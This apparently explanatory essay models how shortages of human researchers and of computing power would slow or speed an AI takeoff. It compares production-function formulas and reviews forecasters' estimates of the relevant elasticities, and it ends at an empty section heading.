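# How personnel and compute bottlenecks change AI takeoff timelines

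## What limits the speed of AI research

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach particular milestones, and the length of takeoff is the time between two of those milestones. That length depends on whether AI research is limited by the people who do it, the computing power it runs on, or both.

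The main reason to expect a short takeoff is a feedback loop. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the modern version. AI systems that can do research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. The loop runs fastest through software (algorithms, data and training methods) because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

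METR, an outside evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the most informative evidence, so outsiders cannot retrace the estimate.

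### People and compute

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

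The extra code had to wait for human review, which became a bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes.

OpenAI's research organisation uses agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. By mid-August 2026 it ran 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

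People may also keep doing work that AI could do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, because they are so uncertain about alignment (whether AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend). This oversight takes researchers' time even if the research could run without it.

A personnel bottleneck is a limit on research speed that comes from work that only people can do, or that someone requires them to do, while their number grows slowly relative to other research inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which is very fast hiring. But it also quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running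 coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months, and no company can hire at that pace.

Compute, the other scarce input, is used both to run experiments, which show researchers whether an idea works, and to run AI systems that do research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs behind its products. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, while frontier companies now employ thousands of human researchers. They divide the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day, on the order of 10 trillion, by the roughly 500,000 that an AI system uses to do a day's worth of a human researcher's work. The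 estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would take no more compute to run than today's models.

A compute bottleneck is a limit on research speed set by the available computing power. Even millions of AI researchers would not remove it if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. The wait could be long if useful experiments have to be run at the scale of frontier models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds that compute may remain the binding limit in that case.

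### A small model of research progress

Two lines of algebra are enough to put people and compute in one forecast:

growth rate of S = R · S^(−β)

R = L^α · C^ζ

S is software efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, relative to the starting date. When S reaches 2, developers can train a model of the same ability with half the compute. L is research labour from people or AI systems, and C is the compute available for experiments, both relative to the starting date. R is research input, the combined effect of labour and compute on the speed of software progress. The difficulty exponent β describes how quickly further software gains become harder as S rises.

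The exponents α and ζ are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If α is 0.55, 1% more labour gives about 0.55% more research input. For larger changes, the multiplier on labour is raised to the power α, so doubling labour multiplies R by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research input, R = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling compute alone multiplies R by about 1.37, while doubling both inputs multiplies it by 1.46 × 1.37, which is 2. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and a formula of this type, a Cobb-Douglas function, has it when the exponents add up to 1. Unlike some other formulas, this one has no Amdahl-style ceiling on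 the gains from increasing a single input, but lopsided growth is inefficient. Ten times the labour with the same compute gives only about 3.5 times the research input.

This is one reason large gains in coding speed produce only modest gains in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering but an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.2. In Greenblatt's formula, making all research labour 1.6 times as productive would multiply R by 1.3. Because engineering is only part of that labour, and software is only part of AI progress, the overall speed-up is smaller still.

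The split between labour and compute also affects how much of past acceleration is credited to AI. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's observed speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli starts from the same speed-up but objects that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share below half.

In some models, constant returns to scale is only a convention. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, assume this without loss of generality because their equation for progress has a separate elasticity for R that absorbs any departure from constant returns. The equation above has no such elasticity, so α + ζ = 1 is a factual claim about research. It means that, at a given level of software, doubling both labour and compute exactly doubles the rate of progress.

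If R stays fixed at 1 and β is 1, software efficiency (S) starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year. At that rate it would grow about 2.7-fold in a year, close to the threefold yearly gain that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. But growth slows, so S reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three and 8 after seven, by which time the growth rate has fallen to 12.5%. The number of researchers, their ability and their machines are unchanged, but each proportional gain now takes eight times the effort. For any β, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last.

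To keep software growing at a steady rate, R has to grow β times as fast as S, so the ratio of their growth rates gives a rough estimate of β. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency and research effort both to have roughly tripled each year, which puts β at about 1. They had no good data on how labs divide their spending, so this comparison is imprecise, and one estimate they list has efficiency across the whole of training rising tenfold a year.

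### How AI labour closes the loop

In the model so far, better software does not speed up the research that produces it. Suppose instead that AI does all the labour. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) models the amount of labour as compute multiplied by efficiency: if each AI researcher needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. This treats efficiency in training models and efficiency in running them as one number, which is convenient but may be wrong. Labour, L, now depends on software efficiency, S, and with compute fixed, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(α−β). Progress accelerates if α is larger than β and slows if α is smaller.

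Chan and colleagues estimate a version of this calculation that leaves out limits on compute and data. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get an exponent of 1.40 on labour and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster than at the start within about a year and a half.

An exponent of 1.40 on labour alone is hard to reconcile with constant returns, under which the exponents on labour and compute sum to 1. Chan and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the high figure. Compute grew quickly over the period studied, so the estimates may attribute to research effort some gains that required the extra compute. This matters because if β is near 1 and α is below it, the loop cannot keep progress accelerating without growth in compute.

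The small model's two equations leave out training time. They assume that every improvement feeds back into research at once, but a frontier training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and shows that AI capability cannot grow to infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. The model's forecasts are therefore likely to be too fast at the end of takeoff, when software would otherwise double in weeks.

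### From Jones's growth model to Davidson's takeoff model

The growth equation is based on a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which researchers produce ideas and ideas raise technology. The model allows for two kinds of diminishing returns. In the first, called stepping on toes, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output, because they duplicate and obstruct each other's work. In the second, called fishing out and represented here by β, researchers find the easy ideas first. With a constant number of researchers, technology in this model cannot sustain even steady exponential growth, and Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by their growing populations. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development fit the model, since each field has needed more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

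Tom Davidson applied this kind of growth model to AI takeoff in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. The definition excludes the further step to AI that far exceeds experts, which Davidson guessed would take less than a year.

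Davidson estimated a distance and then the speed of crossing it. The best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000 in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software, though anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million seemed plausible. Davidson then estimated the speed by simulating spending, hardware and software research. With best-guess inputs, the crossing took about 12 years with human effort alone and about 5 years when AI automated research tasks along the way. When Davidson ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from their ranges of uncertainty, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

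The median was longer for tasks within AI research, at 4.3 years. Davidson thought AI might automate its own field before the wider economy, so this period starts earlier. The companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, puts Davidson's personal odds of a takeoff in under three years at about even, but describes them as not robust. The report's inputs are now out of date. Its median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043, whereas the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now has a median of July 2027 for AI that outperforms top experts, according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026).

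Davidson called the framework compute-centric because it measures the distance to full automation in compute. People still mattered in it, both as a growing research workforce and as the only ones able to do the tasks that AI had not yet mastered. A compute-only projection treats compute as the only scarce research input, so people never hold progress back. Anthropic describes such a future, in which AI systems build their successors and the availability of compute sets the pace, but thinks it more likely that people will keep setting research directions and judging results. In the small model, the two futures differ in who supplies L. If some research work still needs people, how much later does a milestone arrive than in a forecast that counts only compute?

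## Choosing a formula for combining people and compute

The delay caused by a shortage of people depends on how well compute can substitute for them. If a company keeps the same researchers and gets ten times as many chips, its research might go three times as fast, a little under twice as fast or no faster, depending on how the forecaster combines the two inputs. The main choices are the Cobb-Douglas function, the CES function and strict complements. Each turns labour, L, and compute, C, into research input, R, with all three quantities set to 1 at the starting date.

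### Three formulas

The small model's formula for research input is a Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^α · C^ζ

If people stay fixed at L = 1, research input R equals C^ζ, so enough compute can make up for any shortage of people. With ζ at 0.5, a millionfold increase in compute gives a thousand times the research input.

The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, takes a kind of weighted average:

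R = [w · L^ρ + (1 − w) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour at the starting date. The parameter ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%. When ρ is above zero, a company could do research with either input alone. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas with exponents w and 1 − w. When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of one limits what the other can add. Whitfill and Wu explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if labour and compute are complements, a feedback loop that multiplies only AI labour eventually fizzles out for lack of compute.

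Under strict complements, the scarcest input decides:

R = min(L, C)

This is the CES function with ρ at minus infinity and σ at zero. It suits a company that requires a person to approve every experiment. If the reviewers are already busy all day, more chips will not get more experiments approved.

All three formulas have constant returns to scale, provided the Cobb-Douglas exponents add up to 1, so if people and compute both grow a thousandfold, R does too. The formulas give different results only when one input grows faster than the other. The table shows R when people stay fixed and compute grows, with equal weights on the two inputs.

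| Compute relative to the start | Cobb-Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.15 | CES, ρ = −0.2 | CES, ρ = −1 | Strict complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 13 | 10 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 34 | 20 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 102 | 32 | 2 | 1 |

Using only two inputs, people and compute, is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training, and high-quality data as separate possible bottlenecks.

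### Where the ceiling comes from

With people fixed at L = 1, the CES formula becomes R = [w + (1 − w) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ). Because ρ is negative, C^ρ shrinks as compute grows. At ρ = −0.2, it falls to 0.25 with a thousand times more compute and to 0.1 with a hundred thousand times more. As compute grows without limit, C^ρ approaches zero and R approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ). With equal weights (w = 0.5), the ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1. Because the ceiling rises so steeply as ρ nears zero, a small disagreement over ρ can change the maximum speed of research by a factor of about 30.

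Most of the debate is about the opposite case, in which compute is fixed and AI labour grows without limit. The algebra is the same with the inputs swapped, and the ceiling is (1 − w)^(1/ρ). Anyone who uses a CES function to argue that fixed compute would stop an explosion of AI labour must therefore also accept that fixed labour would stop an explosion of compute. If that labour has to come from people, the amount of human labour available sets the ceiling.

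The two ceilings are equal only if the two weights are equal. Otherwise, the ceiling is lower when the fixed input is the one with the larger weight, which matters more at the start. For example, if the weights are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the elasticities in Greenblatt's formula, and ρ is −0.2, research is limited to about 20 times its starting speed with fixed people and about 54 times with fixed compute.

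*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives a human ceiling from a model that divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, a fixed number of researchers caps research output even if the supply of AI labour is unlimited, though the cap rises as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks.

These are ceilings on R, so they limit how fast software can improve from a given level, not the level it can reach. But further gains still get harder as software improves. In the small model with β at 1, suppose that R jumps to 32 on the first day and stays there. Software efficiency would reach 32 in just under a year. By then each proportional gain would take 32 times as much effort as at the start, so the growth rate would be back to its original 100% a year and would keep falling.

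### Why the elasticities move

In a Cobb-Douglas function the elasticities are the exponents, and they never change. In a CES function they depend on the current mix of inputs. Labour's elasticity is its share of the sum inside the brackets:

elasticity of labour = w · L^ρ / [w · L^ρ + (1 − w) · C^ρ]

The elasticities of labour and compute always add up to 1. At the starting date, both inputs equal 1 and labour's elasticity equals its weight, w. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 takeoff model also dealt with these bottlenecks, states this condition in a forum essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Labour's elasticity differs from w as soon as one input outgrows the other.

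If compute grows a thousandfold while the number of researchers stays fixed, then under CES with equal weights and ρ at −0.2, labour's elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.126), or about 0.8, and compute's falls to about 0.2. Adding 1% more researchers would then raise research input by about 0.8% instead of 0.5%, so the personnel bottleneck tightens as compute grows. If CES is right, a forecaster who measures labour's elasticity today and holds it constant will understate how much people matter later in the takeoff.

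The same shift weakens the AI feedback loop when compute is fixed. If AI does all the labour, progress accelerates only while labour's elasticity is greater than β. That elasticity falls as software efficiency improves, because AI labour grows and becomes plentiful relative to compute. Even if β is low enough for the loop to accelerate at first, the acceleration can stop long before R nears its ceiling.

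### The argument from other industries

The research group Epoch AI used this reasoning to argue that a software-only explosion is unlikely. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that, of the software fields Epoch had examined, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both three- to fourfold a year. That suggests compute matters to progress, but it doesn't show how far labour could replace compute. Epoch knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in manufacturing at 0.7. At that value, Epoch wrote, a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

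A σ of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.43 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about five times the starting speed. At this ρ, ten times more labour on fixed compute reduces labour's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.27, which would end most feedback loops. Epoch did not show its calculation, but this fall in elasticity makes its conclusion plausible.

Epoch also argued that programming libraries and, later, language models had automated much of the coding in research without dramatically accelerating science. It called all this evidence low-quality and accepted that AI research might be unusual.

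Some evidence from AI research counts against easy substitution of labour for compute. In *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature and ran some small-scale tests. They found that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not have found them on small models and then scaled them up. However, these advances came from human researchers, who had no reason to look for methods that use vast amounts of labour and few chips.

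Davidson answered Epoch in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which with equal weights puts the maximum speed of AI software progress between 2 and 100 times today's. Davidson judged a maximum below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. Davidson argued that with trillions of superintelligent researchers and today's chips, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and optimise all its software, which are options a washing machine factory doesn't have. Davidson granted that a sceptic could still accept a low maximum. These judgements are intuitions, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has been able to test them.

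Davidson also objects to using manufacturing data at all. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two, but a takeoff forecast has to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

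Studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero. Charles Jones suggests this is because industries eventually reorganise production around whatever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise this way in days or weeks.

A different objection is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments is not fixed even if the number of chips is. A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those near the size of the largest training runs, and that their number does not grow. Davidson answers that this number had fallen over the previous decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress had not slowed.

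Davidson concluded that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by a factor of 100,000 in under a year on fixed hardware. Forethought presents Davidson's essay as a rough note for discussion.

Fewer of these arguments apply when people are the fixed input. More chips do not make human researchers think faster. Reorganisation could still help a lot, since a company with abundant compute could replace careful choices between experiments with automated search. But reorganisation can't remove people from decisions they are required to make. Substitution may therefore be harder when people are scarce than when compute is. A CES function cannot represent this difference because it has a single ρ for both directions.

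### Does the ceiling depend on where you start?

Greenblatt objected, in the comments on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, that the argument for a compute bottleneck can be made from any starting point. In a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical AI company employee, someone could take ρ = −0.4 and conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. Real companies are already far faster than that. Similarly, people with today's staff but only an abacus for compute could underestimate how much modern chips would speed up their progress.

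The mistake in Bob's world is assuming equal weights. Suppose a CES function with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights correctly describes today's companies. For a company with a ten-thousandth of their labour, the same function gives a labour elasticity of about 0.98. Extra labour could speed that company up roughly 10,000-fold before it hit the ceiling. The function can therefore describe both worlds, but its ceiling is only as accurate as the elasticities used for the starting date. Greenblatt thought it would be an astonishing coincidence for labour and compute to be in balance today, given how much faster compute has grown.

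Davidson replied that the market shows that neither input is currently a hard bottleneck. Companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and their researchers keep asking for more compute. In Bob's world nobody would pay for more chips, because Bob could not use the ones he had. This is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but it shows only that both elasticities are well above zero, and the ceiling is sensitive to their exact values. If labour's starting elasticity were 0.3 instead of 0.5, with ρ at −0.2, the ceiling with fixed people would rise from 32 to about 410, and the ceiling with fixed compute would drop to about 6.

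Greenblatt also argued from history. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Labour had grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. Even with the higher figure for labour, the ratio of compute to labour rose 10,000-fold. If the elasticities are equal today and ρ is −0.4, labour's elasticity in 2012 must have been about 0.025, so doubling the number of researchers then would have raised research input by less than 2%. Greenblatt found this hard to believe. If ρ is −0.15, labour's elasticity in 2012 was 0.2, which is much more plausible, so the history is stronger evidence against strong complements than against mild ones.

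The price of compute fell by orders of magnitude, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher under almost any formula except strict complements. The rise in compute per researcher therefore doesn't settle which formula is right. Estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution, statistically requires comparing the change in the ratio of compute to researchers with the change in their relative prices.

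Davidson found the historical argument against the simple CES function fairly compelling, and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2. But the argument doesn't rule out a modified version in which the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those that use about 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. Because companies have scaled up their training runs at least as fast as their total compute, this number has probably not grown in a decade. Davidson estimated that effective labour grew only about tenfold, after allowing for lower average quality and duplicated work. With so small a change in the ratio of labour to experiments, even ρ = −0.4 fits the history. The modified version would also explain why companies keep spending more on compute as chips get cheaper, since they need more compute just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

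Another of Greenblatt's thought experiments is harder to reconcile with the modified version. In it, a company has OpenAI's resources, but its employees are aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would probably make progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would be odd if the gains from better and faster researchers stopped at exactly the human level, so a company whose employees were better and faster than OpenAI's by the same margin should make progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI. Davidson thought this was the strongest argument against the modified version, but not a decisive one.

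Greenblatt saw one way to keep a low ceiling on the gains from labour, which is to treat labour and compute asymmetrically. More compute might always speed up research, because a company can run bigger experiments with the same staff, while more labour might stop helping once the experiments are as well designed as they can be. A shortage of compute would then limit the speed of research in a way that a shortage of people would not, over a wide range. That would undercut the use of a CES function for personnel bottlenecks, except where a rule requires people to do the work.

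### What forecasters chose, and when it matters

The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's published simulation of timelines and takeoff, uses a CES function to combine coding labour with compute for experiments, after applying separate diminishing returns to each. The function treats the two inputs as mild complements, with a median ρ of about −0.15 and a plausible range that includes zero. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project rejected Cobb-Douglas because it allows infinite progress when compute goes to infinity and labour stays constant, which Lifland considered implausible.

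The ceiling in this model applies only to the volume of experiments. The model multiplies that volume by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that automating more of the coding helps less and less once compute for experiments runs short, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. Lifland's own odds of a fast takeoff are higher than the model's, partly because a project with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less compute, a shift the model leaves out.

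Thomas Kwa chose Cobb-Douglas for a smaller model based on this one, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa found the infinity less implausible than Lifland did. Kwa argued that even with infinite compute, people would need days or weeks to reach superintelligence, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times, but after that they might develop in months algorithms that would otherwise take billions of years. Kwa's more practical reason was that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 over the forecast period, and hardly changes in runs that reach 99% automation around 2034.

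According to the table, that reason is good at the lower end of Kwa's range but weaker at the upper end. When one input outgrows the other tenfold, Cobb-Douglas and a CES function with ρ at −0.15 differ by about 10%. At a hundredfold, the CES figure is a third lower. The gap between ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2 is threefold when labour has grown by a factor of 1,000 and sixteenfold at 100,000, though Forethought finds no big difference until about 100,000. Lifland accepted Cobb-Douglas as a reasonable approximation for Kwa's model, where AI never automates all of the work, but not for the AI Futures Model, where AI can automate all coding and labour can outgrow compute by much more.

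With a fixed human staff, how much the choice of formula matters depends on what is growing. If only the stock of chips grows, at the 2.6-fold a year that Kwa assumes until 2029, the ratio of compute to people rises tenfold in about two and a half years and a thousandfold in about seven. For a takeoff of two or three years, Cobb-Douglas and mild complements would then give nearly the same delay. But if software efficiency also rises a hundredfold in those two and a half years, and each gain lets the same chips run more experiments, the ratio of effective compute to people rises a thousandfold in that time. Research input is then 32 under Cobb-Douglas and 13 at ρ = −0.15.

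## Estimating how much research depends on people

The results are sensitive to the convenient assumption that labour and compute have equal weights. With people fixed and a thousand times more compute, the Cobb-Douglas formula multiplies research input by 22 if ζ, the weight on compute, is 0.45, by 32 if it is 0.5, and by 100 if it is two thirds. Forecasters have used values across that range, so the weights matter at least as much as the choice between Cobb-Douglas and a mild CES function.

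A forecast with a personnel bottleneck needs values for α, the elasticity of labour; ζ, the elasticity of compute; and α_H, the human-only elasticity, which is the part of α that belongs to work AI cannot or is not allowed to do. If returns to scale are constant, α and ζ add up to 1, so one estimate gives both. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so forecasters infer them from what companies buy, from how much AI seems to help researchers, and often from judgement.

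### What a company's budget implies

An outsider can estimate α from a company's accounts, provided the company spends its money well. Raising labour by 1% costs 1% of the wage bill and adds α% to research input. Raising compute by 1% costs 1% of the compute bill and adds ζ%. If a dollar spent on researchers bought more research than a dollar spent on chips, the company could rent fewer chips, hire more people and get the same research for less. A company that minimises its costs keeps adjusting until the last dollar buys the same amount either way, and at that point

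α / ζ = wage bill / compute bill

Under constant returns, α is then labour's share of the two bills combined.

The best public figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu cite a report in The Information, a technology news site, that the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. With constant returns, meaning that the two elasticities add up to 1, this gives an α of 700/1,700, or 0.41, and a ζ of 0.59. Without constant returns, the figures determine only the ratio of α to ζ, which is 0.7. If the elasticities added up to 0.8, α would be 0.33 and ζ would be 0.47.

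The estimate depends heavily on what counts as research compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that The Information also reported that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research compute. Training would then have taken $3 billion, enough for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, so much of that money may have paid for experiments. If experiments took 90% of the combined $4 billion, in line with the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, research compute was $3.6 billion and α was only 0.16.

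Cost minimisation is also a strong assumption for companies growing this fast. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, and doubling its chips by only 1.18. Those guesses make α about 2.5 times ζ, so a cost-minimising Anthropic would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. The reader thought it actually spent about 0.28 times as much. Whitfill and Wu accepted that fast hiring may cost a company more than wages, and that large buyers of chips may get discounts.

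Hidden hiring costs would make α higher than labour's share of the budget. If each additional researcher costs OpenAI twice the average salary once recruitment and disruption are included, α/ζ is 1.4 instead of 0.7, and α is 0.58. One company's budget for one year is therefore compatible with values of α from about 0.16 to 0.58.

Newer company accounts would be harder to interpret. In 2024 nearly all research labour was human, so salaries were a fair measure of its cost. Companies now also pay for labour when they run AI agents, and that spending is part of their compute bill. Repeating the calculation for 2026 would require knowing how much of a company's compute ran agents and how much ran experiments.

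### How four labs responded to cheaper compute

A budget gives the elasticities at one date. How they will change as compute outgrows the workforce depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from company data. If a company minimises its costs under a CES function, its compute per researcher follows this equation:

ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute.

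Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook and did not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. Compute prices came from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

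The first version of the model treats labour and raw compute as the two inputs. It gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. As compute became plentiful, the elasticity of labour would fall and a shortage of people would matter less.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

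Both versions start from the fact that labs shifted their spending from wages towards compute. One uses the price of raw compute, which fell sharply relative to researchers' wages over the decade. Labs spent a larger share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, which implies that they were substituting it for researchers. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so much. By this measure, labs spent a larger share on compute even though it became more expensive, which implies that they needed compute and researchers together.

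With the larger of the standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, the 95% range for σ is above about 1.3 in the first version and below about 0.7 in the second. The AI Futures Model uses mild complements, with a ρ of −0.15, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87. That value lies outside both ranges, so this study does not directly support the compromise that many forecasters prefer.

Neither estimate is reliable. In the data, research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. With training compute held constant, that estimate can only reflect whether companies employed fewer people when compute got cheaper, but headcounts at young companies rise for many other reasons. The first estimate does not account for better algorithms also reducing the compute that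 experiments need. Allowing for this would bring its σ closer to 1, though not below it.

In an earlier version of the work, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the control changed it completely. They conceded that this argument is far from conclusive, because if both versions are wrong, the control could make the estimate worse.

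σ also determines whether AI can set off a software explosion on fixed compute. In the notation of the small model, if σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that β be below 1. If σ is exactly 1, α must be greater than β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed human staff and no AI labour.

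### A compute elasticity of two thirds

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill re-examined OpenAI's budget and found that compute made up 59% of spending in the raw figures. When they counted only research staff, included employees' stock compensation and used a broader measure of research spending, compute's share rose to about 75%. They used the average of the two, 0.67, as their central estimate of ζ, which leaves α at about a third.

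They combined this with growth rates for the period after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In continuous rates, OpenAI's compute grew by about 130% a year, its staff by 85% and the efficiency of language model training by 110%. With compute weighted by two thirds and staff by one third, research input grew by about 115% a year. Dividing 115 by 110 gives a β of about 1.05, close to the value of 1 used in the small model.

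If AI did all the labour and compute stayed fixed, α would be only about a third of β, and progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill pointed out that allowing for a compute elasticity of two thirds also cuts other estimates of the returns to software research by a factor of three, which puts them all below the threshold for an explosion.

Ho and Whitfill had little confidence in these inputs. OpenAI's software also improves because of research done elsewhere, so its own staff and compute are an incomplete measure of the effort behind it. The efficiency figure is an average over several years and would hide any recent acceleration. They argued that economists had already learned most of what they could from the existing data and would now learn more from experiments.

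They proposed measuring ζ directly by giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. If a group with ten times the compute made 4.6 times the progress, ζ would be two thirds, and if it made 2.8 times the progress, ζ would be 0.45. They also proposed testing how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much software progress comes from better data. A test at the frontier would be expensive because it needs as much compute as a frontier training run.

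### Greenblatt's and Kwa's judgements

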